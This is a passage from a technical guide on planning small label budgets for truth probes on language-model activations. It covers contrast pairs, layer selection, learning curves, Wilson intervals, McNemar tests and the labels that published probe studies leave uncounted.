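| Wrong labels, or unknown statements, in the test set | Lower measured ceiling | No |
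| A kind of statement missing from the training set | Early plateau on that kind | No, unless labels on other kinds transfer |
| A second feature that always agrees with truth in training | Plateau or reversal where the two disagree | No |
| Labelers who make the same systematic mistake | Rise toward the wrong direction | No |

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured small gains with up to 153,000 conversations. These gains could come from better estimates of the direction or from rare examples that happened to resemble the test tasks. If two features agree on every statement that people can label, as truth and human opinion may, neither more labeled examples nor a different mixture of statements can separate them.

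## Planning a label budget and checking the result

A researcher with 100 labels has to divide them between training and testing. Any other choice, such as the layer or the prompt, has to be made without labels or with some of the 100. With some planning, the researcher can also use the same labels to make the missing comparison of a logistic probe, a mass-mean probe and CCS.

### Decisions to make before labeling

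The researcher first lists the kinds of statement the probe has to work on. There might be four: affirmative and negated claims about which country a city is in, and affirmative and negated translations from Spanish to English.

The researcher next builds at least a few hundred unlabeled contrast pairs for each kind of statement. Both prompts in a pair can contain the question "Is the following statement correct?" and the statement, with one prompt ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". This format also works for negated statements, and using a single wording avoids the problems that mixed templates can cause for CCS. The researcher then normalizes the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each kind.

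The cities and Spanish words should be split between training and testing at this stage, so that none appears in both. Otherwise, a probe that memorizes city-country pairs could look reversed on negated statements for reasons unrelated to truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of affirmative statements about cities, with no access to a language model, and tested them on negated ones. A classifier built from decision trees scored 0.35, well below chance, because it had memorized city-country pairs and the negated dataset repeats every pair with the opposite label.

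It is also best to fix the layer in advance. A middle layer is a sensible default because early layers can rank negated statements backwards. The alternative is to compare layers by cross-validation, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does, repeatedly training on part of the labeled data and testing on the rest. This needs no extra labels, but the choice is unreliable when there are few labels.

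Perez and colleagues tested how reliably cross-validation on five examples could choose among about 12 prompts per task. On average, it closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between a typical prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, had similar trouble ranking image classifiers trained on a few examples. The correlation between estimated and true rankings never exceeded about 0.4.

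A separate validation set of 40 labels would not solve the problem. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 92% on those 40 labels by luck. Real layers make similar errors, which would shrink the overestimate but not remove it.

### One hundred labels over four kinds

The researcher now draws 25 statements of each kind at random and labels them, keeping 15 for training and 10 for testing. This gives 60 training labels and 40 test labels, counting each contrast pair as one label.

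When the 60 training examples are drawn at random, their labels also give an estimate of how often "Yes" is correct, to within about 13 percentage points. If "Yes" is correct for 45 of the 60, normalization has probably removed part of the truth direction, which puts CCS at a disadvantage.

All three probes use the difference *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ between the two activations in a pair. For the mass-mean probe, the researcher flips the sign of this difference whenever "No" is correct, then averages the results. The researcher fits the logistic probe to the same labeled differences, with a penalty chosen in advance. CCS trains once, on all the unlabeled pairs outside the test set, and uses the labels only to choose its sign.

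To draw the learning curves, the researcher shuffles the 15 training statements of each kind and takes the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15. This gives training sets of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 labels. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so a rise in accuracy comes from added labels rather than from a different set of statements. The researcher repeats this for 200 shuffles and plots each probe's mean accuracy at each size, with the range that covers the middle 90% of shuffles. The 40 test statements stay the same, so an unusually easy or hard test set moves the whole curve up or down but mostly preserves its shape.

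The range shrinks to zero at 60 labels because every shuffle then contains the same statements, so it doesn't show that another 60 labels would give the same probe. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) point out in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* that as draws from a small dataset approach its full size, they increasingly reflect that particular dataset. The spread at 8 or 16 labels is more informative.

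Fifteen labels per kind is modest. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, the median half-gain size was between 7 and 17 examples when a probe trained only on the tested kind. If truth behaves like the properties in that study and training on one kind doesn't improve the probe on the others, the supervised curves will probably still be rising at 60 labels. If it does, the curves may be nearly flat by then.

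Setting aside 40 of 100 labels for testing leaves fewer for training than five-fold cross-validation, which trains each probe on 80 labels and uses every label once for testing. Shimabucoro and colleagues found cross-validation the best of several poor options when they had only five labeled images for each of five classes, but every method they tried had at least a 50% chance of missing the true accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Errors should be smaller with 100 labels, but cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of five different probes, none of which is the final one. A reasonable compromise is to report accuracy on the 40 reserved labels and then refit the chosen probe on all 100 before using it.

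### What 40 test labels can show

Suppose a probe classifies 36 of the 40 test statements correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

where *p* is the measured accuracy and *N* the number of test labels. This gives 90% plus or minus 9 points.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. With 100 questions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. If a probe gets every test statement right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the probe's accuracy were certain.

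Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

with *z* = 1.96, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 36 correct out of 40, both run from 77% to 96%. The table compares the Wilson interval with the usual formula for a measured accuracy of 90%.

| Test labels | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
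|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 40 | 81% to 99% | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 87% to 93% |

Beleites and colleagues calculate that an interval 10 points wide requires 141 test cases at 90% accuracy. They also show how a small test set can hide the shape of a learning curve. In one simulation, a classifier of blood cells did exceptionally well with 4 to 10 training examples, but cross-validation on the same small dataset showed two dips instead.

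The 10 test labels for each kind are too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 90%, but enough to detect a reversal. A probe that is 90% accurate on a kind would get three or fewer of the 10 right about once in 100,000 tests. Guessing is harder to rule out, since a probe that guesses gets at least eight right about 5% of the time.

These intervals assume that the test statements are independent. Ten statements about two cities contain less information than ten about ten different cities, because the probe may get every statement about a given city right or every one wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes a correction for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that a correction of this type also gives intervals that are too narrow on small datasets. The simplest solution is to use each city or word only once in the test set.

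### Comparing probes on the same statements

Suppose the logistic probe gets 36 of the 40 statements right and the mass-mean probe gets 32. If each probe had its own 40 test statements, the 10-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. But much of that uncertainty comes from how easy the statements happen to be, which affects both probes when they share a test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommend comparing scores statement by statement.

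Suppose only the logistic probe is right on five statements, only the mass-mean probe is right on one, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 34. Scoring these statements +1, −1 and 0 respectively gives the same average difference of 10 points, but the margin of error falls to about 12 points.

This is still too wide to establish which probe is better. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compare probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the statements that exactly one probe gets right. If *b* is the number that only the first gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

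(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

The test statistic here is 16/6, or 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With only six disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If the probes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The smallest significant lead is six disagreements to none, or 15 percentage points on 40 statements. Smaller differences between the three learning curves should not decide which method to use.

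A researcher can compare the two probes more precisely by finding the statements in the large unlabeled collection on which they disagree and labeling only those. Suppose the probes disagree on 15% of the collection. The researcher labels 20 of these statements at random, and the logistic probe is right on 15 and the other probe on 5. Across the whole collection, the logistic probe's estimated lead is 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 12 points. This interval is narrower than the one from 40 labels on random statements, but the 20 labels don't show how accurate either probe is.

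Zhu and colleagues suggest running a small pilot study, then calculating how many labels are needed to detect a difference of the size observed. They aim for a power of 0.8, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it is real. If one classifier leads another by 7.5 points and they disagree on 15% of examples, a standard formula gives about 210 randomly chosen test labels, or about 30 if only the examples they disagree on are labeled.

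Their method for planning the training set is much less useful here, and a measured learning curve is a far better guide. The method relies on a general bound on how far a classifier's accuracy can be from the best possible. They calculate that bringing this gap within 5 percentage points takes about 40,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, but they undercount the possible classifiers. They count 2³² × 4,097, when 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each can be combined in (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ ways. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million examples.

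### Which statements to label next

Any additional labels should usually go first to kinds of statement missing from the training set, because a probe's answers can be completely reversed on a kind with no labeled examples. Liu and colleagues found that transfer accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, whereas extra examples from the same datasets made little difference. The almost perfect reversal that Jayabahu found disappeared when the training set included the missing kind of conversation, though that set was also larger.

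A missing kind should get more labels if probes transfer to it poorly. Checkervarty suggests training a probe on each kind and testing it on the others, which reuses existing labels. With 15 training labels per kind, these measurements will be rough, but they can reveal a complete failure to transfer.

Negations should be next, if they are not already on the list. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed on them. Negations also take unusually little work to label, because a person who has judged that Paris is in France has also judged that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. Adding or removing "not" could therefore double the 60 training statements without any new judgments. This works only when "not" reverses the truth of the whole statement, which it doesn't do in "Some cities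 are in France", because "Some cities are not in France" is also true.

Once the important kinds of statements are covered, further labels are most useful on statements where good candidate probes disagree, although the direct evidence for this comes from image classifiers rather than truth probes. Statements chosen this way should stay out of the random test set, because they would make accuracy look too low.

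### Signs that a probe has failed

Several failures are easy to recognize when the researcher looks at each kind separately.

| Observation | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect accuracy in training, poor accuracy in testing | Too few labels, or no usable truth direction at this layer | Add labels if the curve is still rising; otherwise try another layer or prompt |
| Accuracy far below 50% on one kind | A second feature agrees with truth on the other kinds and opposes it on this one | Add training labels of that kind, rather than reversing the whole probe |
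| No better than a random probe | The contrast pairs account for the score, or the training found nothing useful | Do not credit the training method |
| Good accuracy on a kind, but a collapse when that kind is left out of training | The labels of the other kinds don't transfer to it | Expect failures on new kinds |

With only 60 labels, the researcher should expect perfect training accuracy, so only the test accuracy in the first row is informative. For the random baseline, the researcher can generate 200 directions with random weights, choose each one's sign with the same 60 training labels, and score them on the same 40 test statements. If a trained probe doesn't beat nearly all of them, training has added little, even if the probe's accuracy is 80%.

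Leaving out a kind requires no additional labels. The researcher trains on the 45 training labels of the other three kinds and tests on all 25 labels of the omitted one. For CCS, the researcher also has to remove the omitted kind's unlabeled pairs from the search.

Another useful baseline is a classifier trained only on the words of the statements. In *How High Is 0.6?*, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But a words-only classifier trained on "larger than" comparisons had an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than" comparisons, presumably because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses every answer. The published accuracies for truth probes on the same test are 0.07, which means nearly every answer was also reversed, and 0.55, which is far above the words-only baseline but still too low to be useful for telling true statements from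 false ones.

### Labels that published counts leave out

The same accounting applies to published results. The table lists labels that influenced a probe, or the choice of data used to evaluate it, but are not included in the headline label count.

| Study | Headline number | Labels left out |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | As little as one unlabeled pair | Labels used to balance the answers, choose the prompt and choose the sign on the test set |
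| Roger's tests of CCS | No training labels | Labels used to choose signs and to keep only datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 examples per dataset | 100 validation labels per dataset to choose attention heads, and up to 5,000 per dataset to choose other settings |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1 to 10 positive examples | Up to 340 or 1,750 negative examples, and, for spam, the labels behind a layer borrowed from earlier work |
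| Checkervarty | 10 to 590 conversations | 290 to 1,908 labeled conversations used to decide when to stop training |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. A researcher can usually choose the sign with a few training labels instead of the test set, with little loss of accuracy if the direction is good. A large validation set is harder to replace, because a researcher without one might choose a much worse layer or set of attention heads.

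When one class is rare, finding examples of it can take most of the labeling effort. If 5% of a model's answers are lies, finding 20 lies by checking random answers takes about 400 judgments, even though the balanced training set will contain only 40 examples. Test sets have the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a case in which a 5-point margin of error requires 396 labeled texts, because only a quarter of them are positive and only those count toward the estimate.

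Keeping only the datasets on which a supervised probe does well is a sensible way to study CCS, but the result then applies only where a truth direction is known to exist. Someone with a new kind of statement needs labels to find out whether one exists. Studies that filter their data this way should report how many datasets they dropped.

The 100-label plan can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the researcher compares the three probes on the 40 test labels, keeps the best one and reports its score. If all three were really 90% accurate and made independent errors, the best score would be about 94% on average. Because the researcher used the 40 labels to choose the probe, they need new ones for an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.
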